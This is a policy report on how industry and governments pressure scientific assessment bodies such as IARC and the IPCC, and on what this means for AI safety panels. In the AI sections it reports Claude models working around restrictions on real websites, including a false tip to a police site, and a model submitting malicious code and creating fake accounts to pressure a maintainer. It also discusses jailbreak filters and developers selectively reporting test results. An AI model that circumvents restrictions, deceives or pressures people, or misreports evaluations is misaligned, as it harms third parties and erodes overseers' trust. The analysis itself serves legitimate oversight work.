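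The EPA says it will evaluate the reviews as it does any other study. It was already reassessing glyphosate, and in September *EPA and HHS Teaming Up on Expanded Review of Glyphosate Weedkiller Safety* (Gillam, 2026) reported that the health department had joined an expanded review. On 5 December, *Does this weed killer cause cancer?* (PBS News, 2026) still described researchers as divided.

### What each tactic changed

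| Tactic | Campaign | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Press donor countries to redirect IARC's budget | Passive smoking | Nothing. The companies gave up |
| Threaten funding through Congress | Glyphosate | Not the classification. No American break with IARC followed for eight years |
| Approach researchers through paid consultants | Passive smoking | Not the result, but the companies obtained confidential information |
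| Pay for rival research | Both | Not IARC's findings. It gave newspapers and lawyers material to quote |
| Propose a rule to ignore small risks | Passive smoking | Nothing. The companies dropped it |
| Campaign to reform the Monographs | Glyphosate and other agents | Possibly some rules, though IARC kept its hazard classes and confidential drafts |
| Misreport a result before the full study appears | Passive smoking | Press coverage, and very likely public opinion |
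| Place criticism under an outsider's name | Glyphosate | Public opinion at most |
| Demand experts' emails and drafts | Glyphosate | Not the classification. It cost the experts time |
| Ask courts to block warnings | Glyphosate | The legal consequences of the finding |

The entry on rules is the least certain. IARC revised its Preamble and retitled its series in 2019, two years after the chemical industry's campaign began. But it had revised the Preamble several times before, its advisers gave scientific reasons for the 2019 changes, and the American Chemistry Council was still dissatisfied with the result.

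None of these tactics is known to have changed a classification, partly because the Working Group meets for about a week, decides by broad agreement and then dissolves, so lobbyists have little time and no single person to win over. The companies had much more success with journalists, legislators and judges, who came to the findings later and could act without reopening the science. An assessment body with good rules to protect its conclusions can still lose control of how others use them.

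The record, however, shows only how companies fought findings that IARC went on to publish. If pressure ever led IARC to leave an agent off its agenda, or led a scientist to decline an invitation, there would be no classification to dispute and perhaps no document recording the pressure.

### Have AI companies used these tactics?

No published document shows an AI company running a campaign of this kind against the International AI Safety Report, the UN AI Panel or the EU Scientific Panel. This is only mildly reassuring, because Philip Morris wrote its plan in 1993 and outsiders could read it only after the 1998 settlement. The oldest of the three AI bodies has existed for three years, and no lawsuit has opened a comparable archive of AI company documents.

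Two documented cases outside these bodies each resemble one of the tactics, and the first involves undisclosed funding. In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics for AI models. OpenAI had paid for it and had access to most of the problems and solutions, but the contract kept Epoch AI from saying so until OpenAI announced its o3 model that December, with a record score on the test. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known who was paying. Epoch AI later said it should have insisted on more openness. The case is milder than the tobacco industry's secret studies because OpenAI was funding a test, not trying to discredit one, but readers of the score still lacked information they needed to judge it.

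In the other case, OpenAI, which was in litigation with Elon Musk, served subpoenas in 2025 on several non-profit groups that had criticised it. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a small group that had campaigned for California's AI safety law, said the company had asked for his private messages about the law. OpenAI answered that it wanted to know who was funding such groups, and that Encode had intervened in the lawsuit on Musk's side. As in Monsanto's case, the company had a legal reason to ask, and people with few resources had to respond. Encode is a campaign group, not an assessment body, but the members of the AI panels also work part-time. Unless a panel decides in advance who owns its drafts and who will pay a lawyer if a company asks for them, each expert would have to deal with such a demand alone.

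## When should evidence produced by companies be admitted?

Companies carry out much of the testing that shows whether their products are dangerous. Pesticide makers pay for the safety studies that regulators require, and AI developers test their models before anyone outside the company can use them. An assessment body would lose much of what anyone knows about a product if it refused this evidence, but accepting it unchecked would let an interested party choose the facts. IARC decides whether to admit a study based on whether the public can read it, regardless of who paid for it.

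### IARC's rule

When IARC reviewed glyphosate in 2015, its Working Groups could use studies of cancer and its mechanisms only if they were published or accepted by a journal. IARC made exceptions for public reports from government agencies and, rarely, for doctoral theses and other finished documents that anyone could read. It held analyses it had commissioned to the same standard. Members could use unpublished sources only for background, such as a chemical's production volume and uses.

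A company study therefore counted if the company had published it, but not if the company had only given it to regulators in confidence. IARC had to assess some animal studies of glyphosate from summaries that other agencies had made public. The European Union's assessors had the full company reports and more studies of rats and mice, according to *Glyphosate toxicity and carcinogenicity* (Tarazona, Court-Marques and colleagues, 2017).

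In 2019 IARC opened a narrow route for unpublished studies of regulated products such as pesticides and medicines. Regulators, and companies acting through them, may make a study public by a date given in the Call for Data. The Working Group can then consider it if the public has enough information to check three things independently:

- *Selective reporting*: whether anyone left out unfavourable outcomes, or whole studies from a larger set.
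- *Quality*: how well the researchers designed, conducted and reported the study.
- *Results*: what the study found.

IARC says that relying on public material makes its reviews transparent and keeps members from citing premature findings. Selective reporting is the hardest of the three to check because the evidence of it lies outside the study. For example, even a flawless report on one mouse experiment doesn't show whether the company ran others.

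The new route also depends on the owner's consent, at least in the United States. *Glyphosate* (Perron and Bloem, 2018), a US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reply to public comments, explains that the agency can't post company studies because they are proprietary. People can request them under freedom of information law, but they must declare that they don't work for a pesticide producer, and the agency tells the owner who received the data. Some readers can get a study released on those terms, but it is hardly public in IARC's sense.

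### Two collections of evidence on gene damage

IARC found strong evidence that glyphosate damages genes, but the EPA found no convincing evidence that it does so in living animals that swallow it. In *How did the US EPA and IARC reach diametrically opposed conclusions*, Benbrook (2019) counted the tests, or assays, that each agency had used. One study often contains several assays.

| Substance tested | Company assays | Positive | Published assays | Positive |
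|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure glyphosate | 52 | 1 (2%) | 52 | 35 (67%) |
| Weedkillers containing glyphosate | 43 | 0 | 65 | 49 (75%) |
| AMPA, which forms when glyphosate breaks down | 0 | – | 5 | 5 (100%) |
| All | 95 | 1 (1%) | 122 | 89 (73%) |

Differences in the kinds of test do not fully explain the gap. Tests for mutations in bacteria made up 51 of the 95 company assays but only seven of the published ones. These tests are cheap, the EPA requires only one of them, and none of the companies' 51 was positive. Without the bacterial tests, the gap is just as wide, with one positive in 44 company assays and 88 in 115 published ones. It also appears within a single kind of test. In tests on living mammals for micronuclei, a sign of broken chromosomes, one of 29 company assays was positive, compared with ten of 20 published ones.

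Both collections probably lean toward the results their producers prefer. Academics have more reason to write up a positive result than a negative one. Company scientists, as Benbrook describes, sometimes record an assay as negative despite a response, because the dose was excessive or was poisoning the cells in some other way. His own definition favors positive results, since one significant response at any dose makes an assay positive. If researchers test a harmless substance at four doses, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 19%. That would inflate the published share, but it is far below 73%.

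IARC's main tables contained 118 assays, of which 83 were positive. The EPA cited 51 of the 118. Benbrook's tables show that 53 of the 67 it left out were on fish, worms, plants and other non-mammals. Perron and Bloem call such assays irrelevant to the risk of gene damage in people. Leaving them out is a reasonable scientific choice, and it accounts for most of the omissions. Perron and Bloem also count 15 acceptable animal cancer studies in the EPA's review and eight in IARC's.

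The EPA answered Benbrook briefly in *Glyphosate* (Perron, 2020), a second reply to comments. Perron reported that Benbrook's tables had turned up one study worth re-examining, which didn't change the agency's view. Perron also objected that many studies of weedkillers neither measured the dose of glyphosate nor identified the other ingredients, so nobody could tell what had caused an effect. An editorial in the journal that published Benbrook, quoted in FERN's *Untangling the cancer risks of glyphosate*, was more conciliatory, saying that the EPA had concentrated on residues in food and IARC on people who work with the products, and that both matter.

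Benbrook had an interest too, which he declared in the paper. He had served since 2016 as an expert witness for people suing over glyphosate. But his public tables list every assay he counted, so a sceptic can recount them without trusting him. A recount would still miss studies that companies never submitted or academics never published, and Benbrook acknowledges that their number is unknown.

IARC's rule excluded a body of evidence that was 99% negative and left one that was mostly positive. A rule about admission can therefore skew the evidence before anyone has judged the studies. The percentages don't establish whether glyphosate damages genes, because one careful assay can outweigh ten poor ones. An assessment body could make the effect of its rule visible by reporting, for each finding, how the evidence divides between companies and other sources.

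### A published review with hidden authors

Readers of a published paper may not know who wrote it. In 2000 Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro published a review concluding that Roundup "does not pose a health risk to humans". It became one of the most cited papers on glyphosate. In an email released in 2017, a Monsanto employee proposed a new paper. The company would write it, and outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". The employee recalled that Monsanto had handled the 2000 review the same way.

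The journal retracted the review in November 2025 (Retraction Watch, *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court*, 2025). Its editor, Martin van den Berg, said he had received no complaint until that July, when Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes, who had studied the paper's influence, asked for a retraction. He was mainly concerned that Monsanto employees had apparently helped write the paper without being named as authors. He also objected that its conclusions about cancer relied on unpublished Monsanto studies although other studies existed. According to Nestle's (2026) list of points from the retraction notice, the authors may also have received undisclosed payments from Monsanto.

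Bayer replied that the acknowledgements thanked Monsanto scientists for "significant contributions". In July 2026, *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* (Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues) called on the journal to reverse its decision. Several of the signatories work for chemical companies. Van den Berg's concerns were mostly about authorship, so the retraction doesn't show that the studies behind the review were wrong, but it does mean that for 25 years readers took a company's account of its own product for an independent one. The EPA has said that its next assessment of glyphosate won't rely on the retracted review, according to The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025).

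IARC can screen out reviews that contain no original data, which gives it some protection from papers like this one. Without such a filter, a published review can bring in confidential company studies that a body would refuse if the company submitted them directly. A body should therefore ask who wrote each important paper, published or not, who paid for it and who holds the data. The answers may be false, but a false written answer is easier to punish than an omission.

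### The farm study that IARC could not use

The Agricultural Health Study, led by scientists at the US National Cancer Institute, follows people licensed to apply pesticides in Iowa and North Carolina. *Cancer Incidence among Glyphosate-Exposed Pesticide Applicators in the Agricultural Health Study* (De Roos, Blair and colleagues, 2004) reported early results on 57,311 of them, and IARC used it. By 2015 the researchers had newer results in draft. Aaron Blair, one of the researchers, chaired the Working Group on glyphosate, but the group followed the rule and did not consider the drafts.

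Reuters revealed this in June 2017. According to the reprint in Food Quality & Safety, Blair had testified that the new data showed no link between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma and would have changed IARC's analysis. Two statisticians who read the drafts for Reuters agreed that the drafts showed no link. IARC (2017) replied two days later that nobody had told its staff about the unpublished results and that the Working Group had not considered unpublished results from any study.

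Gillam (2017), writing for a campaign group, said the Reuters story wrongly accused Blair of withholding data. An update to her article reports that Monsanto had given the journalist the documents and talking points. Monsanto's motive was plain, but the figures in the drafts would have been the same whoever had passed them on.

Andreotti and colleagues published the results in 2018 and found no statistically significant link between glyphosate and any cancer among 54,251 applicators. The heaviest users had a relative risk of 0.87 for non-Hodgkin lymphoma compared with people who had never used it (95% confidence interval 0.64 to 1.20). Their relative risk for acute myeloid leukaemia was 2.44, but the interval ran from 0.94 to 6.32, so chance could explain the increase.

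The EPA's combined estimate for lymphoma had been 1.27 (1.01 to 1.59). Perron reports that it fell to 1.14 (0.87 to 1.50) once the agency added the 2018 results, and was no longer statistically significant. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Glyphosate-Based Herbicide Exposure* notes that only 63% of the farm study's participants completed the follow-up interview about five years after joining. The researchers had to estimate the missing answers, and errors in recording who used glyphosate would tend to hide a real effect.

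In 2015, the rule made IARC's review of the human evidence less accurate because it excluded the most recent results from the largest study. It is less certain that the rule changed the classification. The federal reviewers of November 2026 had the published farm results, and their reading of the human studies still fits the grade of *limited*. Even if the Working Group had lowered the grade to *inadequate*, today's rules would allow Group 2A based on sufficient animal evidence and strong evidence of gene damage in human cells. The classification would then have depended on the mechanistic evidence, on which IARC and the EPA disagreed most.

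There was still a good case for keeping the drafts out. Food Quality & Safety reports that they contained margin notes and suggested changes. Outsiders could not have checked them. If a chair could introduce unpublished work from his own study, Monsanto could reasonably ask to do the same. IARC's more serious failure is that it has not reassessed glyphosate since the results came out in 2018. An assessment body can keep IARC's rule and avoid most of this harm in two ways. It can ask members to declare relevant unpublished results early, so it can press for publication or postpone the meeting. It can also commit to reopening a finding when a major study appears.

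### Putting a system card through the three tests

AI's closest equivalent to a pesticide company's safety file is the *system card*, a developer's own published account of a model's evaluations and safety measures. It is public, so it meets IARC's basic condition, but many of its results would fail the three tests. The examples below come from Anthropic's 2026 publications on its Claude Fable models and are the kinds of results a system card contains.

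| Published result | Selective reporting | Quality | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, which grades whether a project's maintainer would accept AI-written code | Not without a list of every run | Partly, from the test maker's description | Yes, if the test maker or someone with the tasks reruns them |
| A new filter on Fable 5 blocked a reported jailbreak in more than 99% of cases | Not without a list of every trial | Only with the prompts and the number of attempts | Amazon, which found the jailbreak, could retest it, but the public could not |
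| Eight other models could produce the same demonstration of a software flaw | Not without knowing what else Anthropic tried | Only with the prompts and the code | Yes, for anyone with the prompts and access to the models |
| Government researchers found the safeguards extremely strong | No | No | Only if the government publishes its tests |

The coding score comes closest to passing. Another company, Cognition, made the test, and customers can use the model, so publishing a false score would be risky. The government researchers' opinion is the weakest evidence in the table because readers have only Anthropic's word for it, although it sounds the most independent. An assessment body should treat Anthropic's statement as a reason to ask the government for the results.

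If a developer withdraws a model or changes a filter, nobody can repeat an earlier test on the same system. The assessment body could ask developers to keep each assessed version available to approved testers for a fixed period, such as two years.

None of the four results passes the test for selective reporting, and better reporting of individual results wouldn't help. Suppose a filter really stops 90% of attacks. The developer tests it ten times, with 50 new attacks each time, and publishes only the best score. There is about a 69% chance that the published score will be 96% or higher. A reader could examine that test closely and find nothing wrong with it. All ten results together would cover 500 attacks and usually give an estimate within three percentage points of the true figure.

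A full register of tests would close this gap. The developer would enter each test before running it, with the date, the model version, the active safeguards and what it planned to measure. Afterwards it would add the outcome, or the reason for abandoning the test. Readers could then see if a published score was the best of ten, or if a developer had planned a test of biological knowledge and never reported it. The register could list a sensitive test by subject, without the questions or answers.

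Developers run many informal experiments, and requiring them to register every one would make the important ones hard to find. The register could be limited to tests that appear in a system card or inform a decision to release a model, along with earlier versions of those tests. A dishonest company could still run tests without registering them, so an outsider would have to compare the register with the company's computing records.

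### The UN AI Panel's own evidence

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned in its *Preliminary Report* that companies largely design the safety evaluations of their own models. It added that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Without the kind of rigorous outside assessment that medicines and aircraft undergo, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

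Tucker and colleagues object that the Panel then relied on much the same evidence. The Panel's claims about capability rest heavily on benchmark scores and forecasts of how fast AI agents are improving, evidence that Tucker and colleagues call "developer-produced and developer-adjacent". They accept that a panel may use such material but want the panel to explain how it corrects for the source.

The objection is fair, though the evidence is more mixed than it suggests. The Panel's chart of progress uses data from Epoch AI, which doesn't develop the models. But OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, one of the chart's three tests. The best FrontierMath score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. OpenAI's funding doesn't make the scores wrong, and other tests show the same steep rise. But a minister reading the chart should be able to see that OpenAI funded the test.

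The Panel could hardly have avoided developers' evidence altogether. It reports that private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025. But it could have labelled each important figure as coming from a developer alone, from a developer with an outside check, or from an independent test. This would have taken little work and let readers see which conclusions they could still accept if they distrusted every company.

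### What developers know and what outsiders find

Some facts about AI systems exist only in developers' records. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026), Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The site's staff marked it as spam and had no way to know that an AI model under test had written it.

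A rule against all company evidence would have excluded this disclosure. The disclosure also deserves more trust than a favourable benchmark score because it embarrassed Anthropic. Courts have long applied similar reasoning to statements people make against their own interest. But the same document contains claims that help Anthropic, such as its judgement that the impact was minimal. An assessment body could accept that the incidents happened and still ask how many records the company searched, how it chose them and what it would have counted as serious.

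Outsiders can find things that developers have missed or have less reason to look for. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute was testing Claude Mythos 5 when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute then replayed the scenario. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October, reported that the model attacked just as often when told that the target was a real, unrelated person. Anthropic published its own assessment and called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The two accounts come from organisations with different interests and agree on the main facts.

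Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) compares the two models' benchmark scores with their grades on real tasks. The models roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, but when Epoch staff graded them by hand on tasks from the staff's own work, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 17 points lower than Claude Fable 5.2. The tasks came from one employer, so the gap may differ elsewhere, but a system card full of benchmark scores would not have shown it.

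These sources are independent to different degrees. The AI Security Institute belongs to a government that wants good relations with developers, and it needs their cooperation to test a model with its safeguards off. Epoch AI has taken money from OpenAI. The Panel also mentions databases of AI incidents kept by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. These databases don't need a developer's permission, but they can record only what somebody has noticed and reported. A body can be more confident in a finding when sources with different weaknesses support it.

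### Results that nobody can safely publish

IARC's rule excludes studies that the public can't examine. An AI body can't be as strict with results that could help an attacker. Jackson and colleagues recommend tiered disclosure, which lets trusted experts see more detail than the public. There are two main ways to arrange this.

In a *secure reading room*, the body's experts examine the company's full records but can't take copies away. They can judge whether the test was well designed and, if the records include the full register, whether the company has reported selectively. But the public sees only the experts' conclusion, experts who have signed a confidentiality agreement may find it hard to answer critics, and the company still decides which files to put in the room. Under the EPA's arrangement for pesticide studies, the owner of the data also learns who has asked for it, which could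 discourage people who depend on the industry for work. A reading room should avoid this.

In *independent replication*, an outside laboratory runs its own tests on the model and publishes a summary with the version, date, general method and result, but not the dangerous details. This checks the claim against new data, so the public no longer depends on the company's records. Replication costs more, needs scarce specialists and can't show what other tests the company ran. It also loses most of its value if the company can veto the summary or end the laboratory's access after a bad result.

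| Arrangement | Selective reporting | Quality | Results | Whom the public has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company publishes a summary | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked | The company |
| Experts use a reading room | Checked if the register is complete | Checked | Checked against the company's own data | The experts, and the company for the files |
| Outside laboratory repeats the test | Unchecked | Checked for the new test | Checked with new data | The laboratory |

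The two arrangements work best together, because experts in the reading room can pick out the results that matter most or look least reliable, and the laboratory can repeat those. If the body has only read a company's records, it should say so next to the finding and lower its stated confidence. It should not base its most serious conclusions, or its most reassuring ones, on records like these alone.

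Commercial secrets need less protection than dangerous ones. A competitor gains little from the test records of a model that its developer replaced a year ago, so the body could agree to keep commercial details confidential for 12 months and then publish them. Instructions for a weapon stay dangerous much longer. The body should make developers state which reason applies to each omission, because a company could otherwise call an embarrassing result a security risk. California's frontier AI law is a useful model. It lets developers remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from the documents they must publish, but they have to describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

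### What state laws will supply

Three American states have begun to require some of this evidence. The audit dates below come from the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), and the other dates come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

| From | State | Duty on large developers | Possible use to an assessment body |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | California | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers | Comparing a company's promises with its conduct |
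| 1 January 2027 | New York | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours | Earlier warning of serious incidents |
| Start of 2027 | Illinois | Duties similar to those in California and New York | Another official record of the same incidents |
| 2028 | Illinois | Undergo an independent audit every year | An outside check on the company's records |

The incident reports go to state officials, not to the public or the United Nations. California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymised summary every year from 2027. These summaries will help an assessment body count incidents, but not match them to particular models. The body would need an agreement with the states or the developers to see the reports themselves. A developer could send the body a copy of whatever it files in New York.

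The laws also cover only incidents that count as critical. The false tip to the Philadelphia police harmed nobody and would probably not qualify, but it revealed something about how the model behaves when it meets a restriction. Airlines and hospitals learn a great deal from such near misses. Until a law requires developers to report them, an assessment body will have to ask companies about them and rely on honest answers.

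The Illinois audits could do the most to counter selective reporting, because an auditor inside the company could compare a register of tests with the computing records. How much they help depends on how broadly the auditors interpret their task and how much they publish. The audits don't begin until 2028, too late for the UN AI Panel's first full report, which is due in May 2027.

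## What can governments do to an assessment body, and what protects it?

Companies have to influence an assessment body from outside, but governments pay for it, sit on its council and employ many of its experts. Governments can cut its funding, leave it, choose its leaders, delay its work, edit its text, withhold scientists and data, or tell the public to ignore it. In 2026 the United States did several of these things to IARC without formally leaving.

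### The American break with IARC

The United States left WHO in January 2026, a year after President Trump announced the decision. According to HealthDay's *Trump Officially Cuts Ties With WHO, Ending Decades-Long Partnership* (2026), the administration blamed WHO's handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform and political pressure from some members. IARC is part of WHO but has its own member states, budget and Governing Council. American delegates still took their seats on that council in May.

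In March 2026, the Genetic Literacy Project, a website on biotechnology and farming, reprinted part of a news report that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) was cutting ties with IARC (*U.S. defunding International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC)*, 2026). According to the report, NIH had not announced the decision, which would probably also end long-running work with the National Cancer Institute and other federal bodies. NIH was IARC's largest grant funder in 2025.

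IARC's Governing Council met in Lyon on 27 and 28 May. IARC's *Minutes of the First Meeting* (2026) record that the American delegate, Julie Jolles, congratulated the agency on its scientific achievements and asked it to avoid the word "equity" and references to gender. IARC's *Minutes of the Third Meeting* (2026) record that on the second day she supported IARC's "foundational mission" but refused to endorse its strategy for 2026 to 2030 because of the terms "equity" and "gender mainstreaming". The chair, Dorothy Keefe of Australia, replied that "gender mainstreaming" did not appear in the document and proposed a footnote to explain "equity". The Council adopted the strategy.

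That same day, the State Department and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a joint statement against IARC. On 8 June, HHS published a reworded version, the *Joint Statement on Preeminence of US Government Regulating Health Risks for Americans*. In it, the government accused IARC of blurring hazard and risk and of "advancing politicized narratives" that people cite in American legal disputes, and argued that IARC's conclusions "should not automatically be treated as definitive in the United States". Fisher (2026), in *U.S. govt denounces WHO agency whose work fuels lawsuits*, described this as a move to cut the influence of a group whose work trial lawyers often use.

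Readers do confuse hazard with risk, so part of the complaint is fair. But the government's only example, that IARC equated red meat with tobacco, is wrong, because IARC put red meat one class below tobacco. The government also insisted that American institutions should make American regulatory decisions, which IARC has never disputed.

As far as the public record shows, the United States is still a member of IARC. A member must give six months' notice before leaving, and the May minutes record such a notice only from Iran. IARC's staff association spoke of a "possible withdrawal" by the United States, but the June statement announced neither a withdrawal nor an end to American dues. On 27 May, the Council gave the United States a two-year seat on its new budget committee, according to IARC's *Minutes of the Second Meeting* (2026).

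The United States has therefore broken with IARC scientifically and politically, but not yet legally. This may be more awkward for IARC than a formal withdrawal, because a state that leaves loses its say over the agency, while the United States can disparage IARC's findings and still help shape its budget. Under IARC's statute, a member loses its vote only when its arrears reach the amount it owed for the previous year, so a government could stop paying for about a year and keep voting.

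### What the loss of one large contributor would cost

IARC's members pay compulsory dues, known as assessed contributions. IARC's *Assessed Contributions and Core Voluntary Contributions from Participating States in 2026–2027* explains that all members split 70% of the budget equally and the remaining 30% according to their economic capacity.

IARC's dues for 2026 total €26.1 million, according to its *Status of Collection of Assessed Contributions and CVCA from Participating States* (2026). Seventy per cent of that, €18.3 million, is split equally among 30 members, who each pay about €610,000. IARC divides the other €7.8 million into units. Members with the largest economies pay eight units each, and those with the smallest pay none.

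We can estimate the American share from these rules. If we sort the 30 members by their shares of the UN's general budget, using the thresholds that IARC adopted in May, they pay about 58 units in total, at about €135,000 each. The United States then owes about €1.1 million on top of the equal share, or €1.7 million in all. The estimate is rough because the old thresholds apply to existing members until 2028, but it fits the figure of about $2 million a year in Williams's *House committee defoliates NIH funding for WHO program*, a report on an earlier dispute over glyphosate.

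Most of the American money comes as grants. IARC's *Director's Report* (2026) lists €3.48 million in NIH grants for 13 research projects in 2025. IARC spent €22.1 million of voluntary funding in 2025, about 45% of its total spending, which implies a total of roughly €49 million.

| American money | Amount | Share of IARC's yearly spending |
|---|---|---|
| Dues (estimate) | €1.7 million | 3.4% |
| NIH grants signed in 2025 | €3.5 million | 7.1% |
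| Both | €5.2 million | 10.5% |

Some of the grants may cover more than one year, so the yearly loss could be smaller. Other governments have replaced only a little of the money so far. Germany promised an extra €600,000 for 2026 and Brazil about €100,000, which together would cover about 14% of the total.

IARC could survive the loss of a tenth of its money, but some programmes would lose more than others. Donors earmark most voluntary money for particular projects, so IARC cannot simply move a French grant for one study to a programme that has lost American support. The Monographs programme is vulnerable because dues do not fully pay for it. In February, IARC's Scientific Council, which advises the agency on research, stressed the Monographs' "urgent need for sustainable financing". In May, Belgium's delegate complained that IARC ranked the programme among its highest priorities without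 giving it stable funding.

The equal shares protect IARC from dependence on one state. The United States has a 22% share of the UN's general budget but pays only about 6.5% of IARC's dues, by the estimate above. However, Morocco owes the same €610,000 basic share as the United States, which discourages poorer countries from joining.

IARC has faced American threats to its funding before. During the congressional dispute over glyphosate, the House Appropriations Committee withheld funding for the agency, Williams reports. IARC kept its classification of glyphosate, and NIH was again its largest grant funder in 2025. A threat from one committee may end when its chairman or majority changes, but IARC has less protection when the administration directs the agencies that award the grants.

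### Slower ways to squeeze a budget

Governments can weaken an agency without a public quarrel by freezing its budget or paying late. IARC is planning for zero nominal growth, which means its budget stays the same in euros while prices rise. If prices rise by 2% a year, a frozen budget loses about 6.5% of its buying power in three and a half years, as much as IARC's dues would lose if the United States left.

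Unpaid dues rose from €6.5 million to €10.2 million during 2025, according to IARC's *Annual Financial Report 2025*. The external auditor told the Council that two members owed most of the money. IARC had already moved €4.2 million from a special fund in 2024 to cover the gap, and by May 2026 it had received none of the late payments meant to restore the fund.

Iran gave notice on 20 February 2026 that it would leave IARC, and its withdrawal was due to take effect on 20 August. It had joined in 2018 and owed €5.4 million, roughly nine years of dues, so it had apparently paid very little. Its exit therefore costs IARC almost no income, but the agency had already been harmed by planning its work around money that never arrived. Austria told the Council that it would not accept higher dues to make up for Iran's departure.

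IARC's staff association reported that the agency had abolished senior scientific posts before the end of 2025 and that four long-serving staff members had left. It said that the overwhelming majority of such losses were in scientific positions. IARC was therefore losing expertise before anyone knew whether the United States would stop paying its dues.

The Council adopted four financial resolutions in May:

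- *A budget committee* will examine IARC's finances and advise the Council. Its members are Brazil, China, France, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, together with the Council's chair.
- *New rules for dues* create a cheaper class of membership. States that pay less than 0.05% of WHO's assessed budget will owe half the basic share, about €300,000 at present rates, and no extra units. The new thresholds apply at once to states that join and from 2028 to existing members.
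- *A general reserve* will hold the dues of members that owe at least two years' money. IARC will not plan to spend these sums until they arrive.
- *An extra year* for the working group on financing will give it time to hand over to the new committee.

Japan and Switzerland wanted more time to study some of the proposals. Jolles argued against delay because, without the new thresholds, dues would rise for 17 members and fall for five from 2027, whereas with them dues would rise for only one member and fall for one. The Council deferred none of the four resolutions. The reforms should make IARC's income more predictable, but they won't replace American grants because the Council added no money to the overall budget.

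A shortage of money also gives governments more influence over the agenda, because they can affect which research survives a cut without changing any classifications. IARC has sorted its planned projects into five tiers, using more than 40 criteria and rankings from its governing bodies. Belgium objected that some topics with uncertain evidence had received more protection than established causes of cancer such as tobacco.

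### Withholding experts and data

A government can stop the scientists it employs from taking part in an assessment. Katie O'Brien and Stella Koutros, who served in IARC's Working Group on talc and acrylonitrile in 2024, both worked at NIH institutes. If NIH had stopped its staff from taking part that year, the group would have lost two people who had led important studies of the agents under review. The remaining members could still have read the two scientists' published papers, but none of them would have known the data as well.

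The loss of future studies may do more harm. IARC (2026), in a report on its work with the United States, describes American investigators and groups of workers as central to long-term studies of nuclear workers and uranium miners. American institutes also fund research on other suspected carcinogens that is used in the Monographs. If that research ends, a Working Group ten years from now may have to grade evidence as limited because nobody finished the study that would have settled the question.

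A government can withhold a senior expert from an assessment body. In February 2025 the Trump administration kept American delegates away from a meeting of the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, in Hangzhou, China. The delegates included Katherine Calvin, NASA's chief scientist and co-chair of one of the IPCC's three working groups. NASA also ended a contract for staff who supported that group. The meeting went ahead, but the group had to manage without its co-chair and much of its staff.

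### Choosing the chair and the timetable

Governments elect the IPCC's chair, so they can replace one they dislike when the term ends. In 2001, when the American scientist Robert Watson was chair, a lobbyist for the oil company ExxonMobil sent the White House a memo asking whether the United States could have him replaced. The following year the United States supported Rajendra Pachauri of India, who beat Watson by 76 votes to 49.

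The memo doesn't prove that ExxonMobil caused the American decision, and many developing countries had their own reasons to want a chair from the developing world. The change of chair also didn't produce milder findings. The IPCC's next assessment, in 2007, called the warming of the climate "unequivocal". A new chair has limited power over a report written by hundreds of scientists who must support each statement with published research.

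Delay is harder to recognise as pressure because there is usually a respectable argument for it. At three meetings between August 2024 and October 2025, governments failed to agree on a timetable for the IPCC's next assessment. Many wanted the main reports ready for a UN review of climate action in 2028. India, Saudi Arabia and others objected that a tight schedule would make it harder for scientists from developing countries to contribute. That concern is real, but reports that arrive after the review will have less influence on it.

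### What line-by-line approval buys and costs

IPCC scientists write long reports and condense each into a Summary for Policymakers. Governments accept the long report without editing its chapters, but they approve the summary line by line and by consensus, so one determined government can hold up a sentence.

The authors first send a draft to governments, which return written comments. Delegates and authors then meet for about a week. The chair puts each sentence on a screen, delegates propose changes, and the authors say whether each change is consistent with the chapters. A smaller group works separately on disputed sentences and tries to find wording everyone can accept. The authors can refuse false statements but can't force governments to keep true ones, so pressure works mostly by getting them removed or made vague.

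In return, governments give up some of their freedom to reject the report. Ministers can't easily dismiss a sentence that their own government's delegates approved, and negotiators at climate talks can start from findings that every country has accepted. Delegates also learn what the report contains and why the authors chose particular words. Few governments would study it so closely if they had no part in approving it.

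Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist, helped lead a chapter of the IPCC's 2014 report. In an open letter, he wrote that delegates in Berlin could agree on the summary's section on international cooperation only by removing whatever made any government uncomfortable. They deleted about three-quarters of the text. Governments also took out figures that grouped countries' emissions by income. The deleted material stayed in the full report, but ministers and journalists are much more likely to read the summary.

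Line-by-line approval did not prevent the IPCC's 2007 report from wrongly stating that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. That error led to the panel's best-known reform. In 2010 the UN and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the panel's procedures. The reviewers recommended stronger management, a policy on conflicts of interest, better handling of review comments and clearer rules for describing uncertainty. They also found the approval sessions too cumbersome and wanted governments to submit written comments beforehand.

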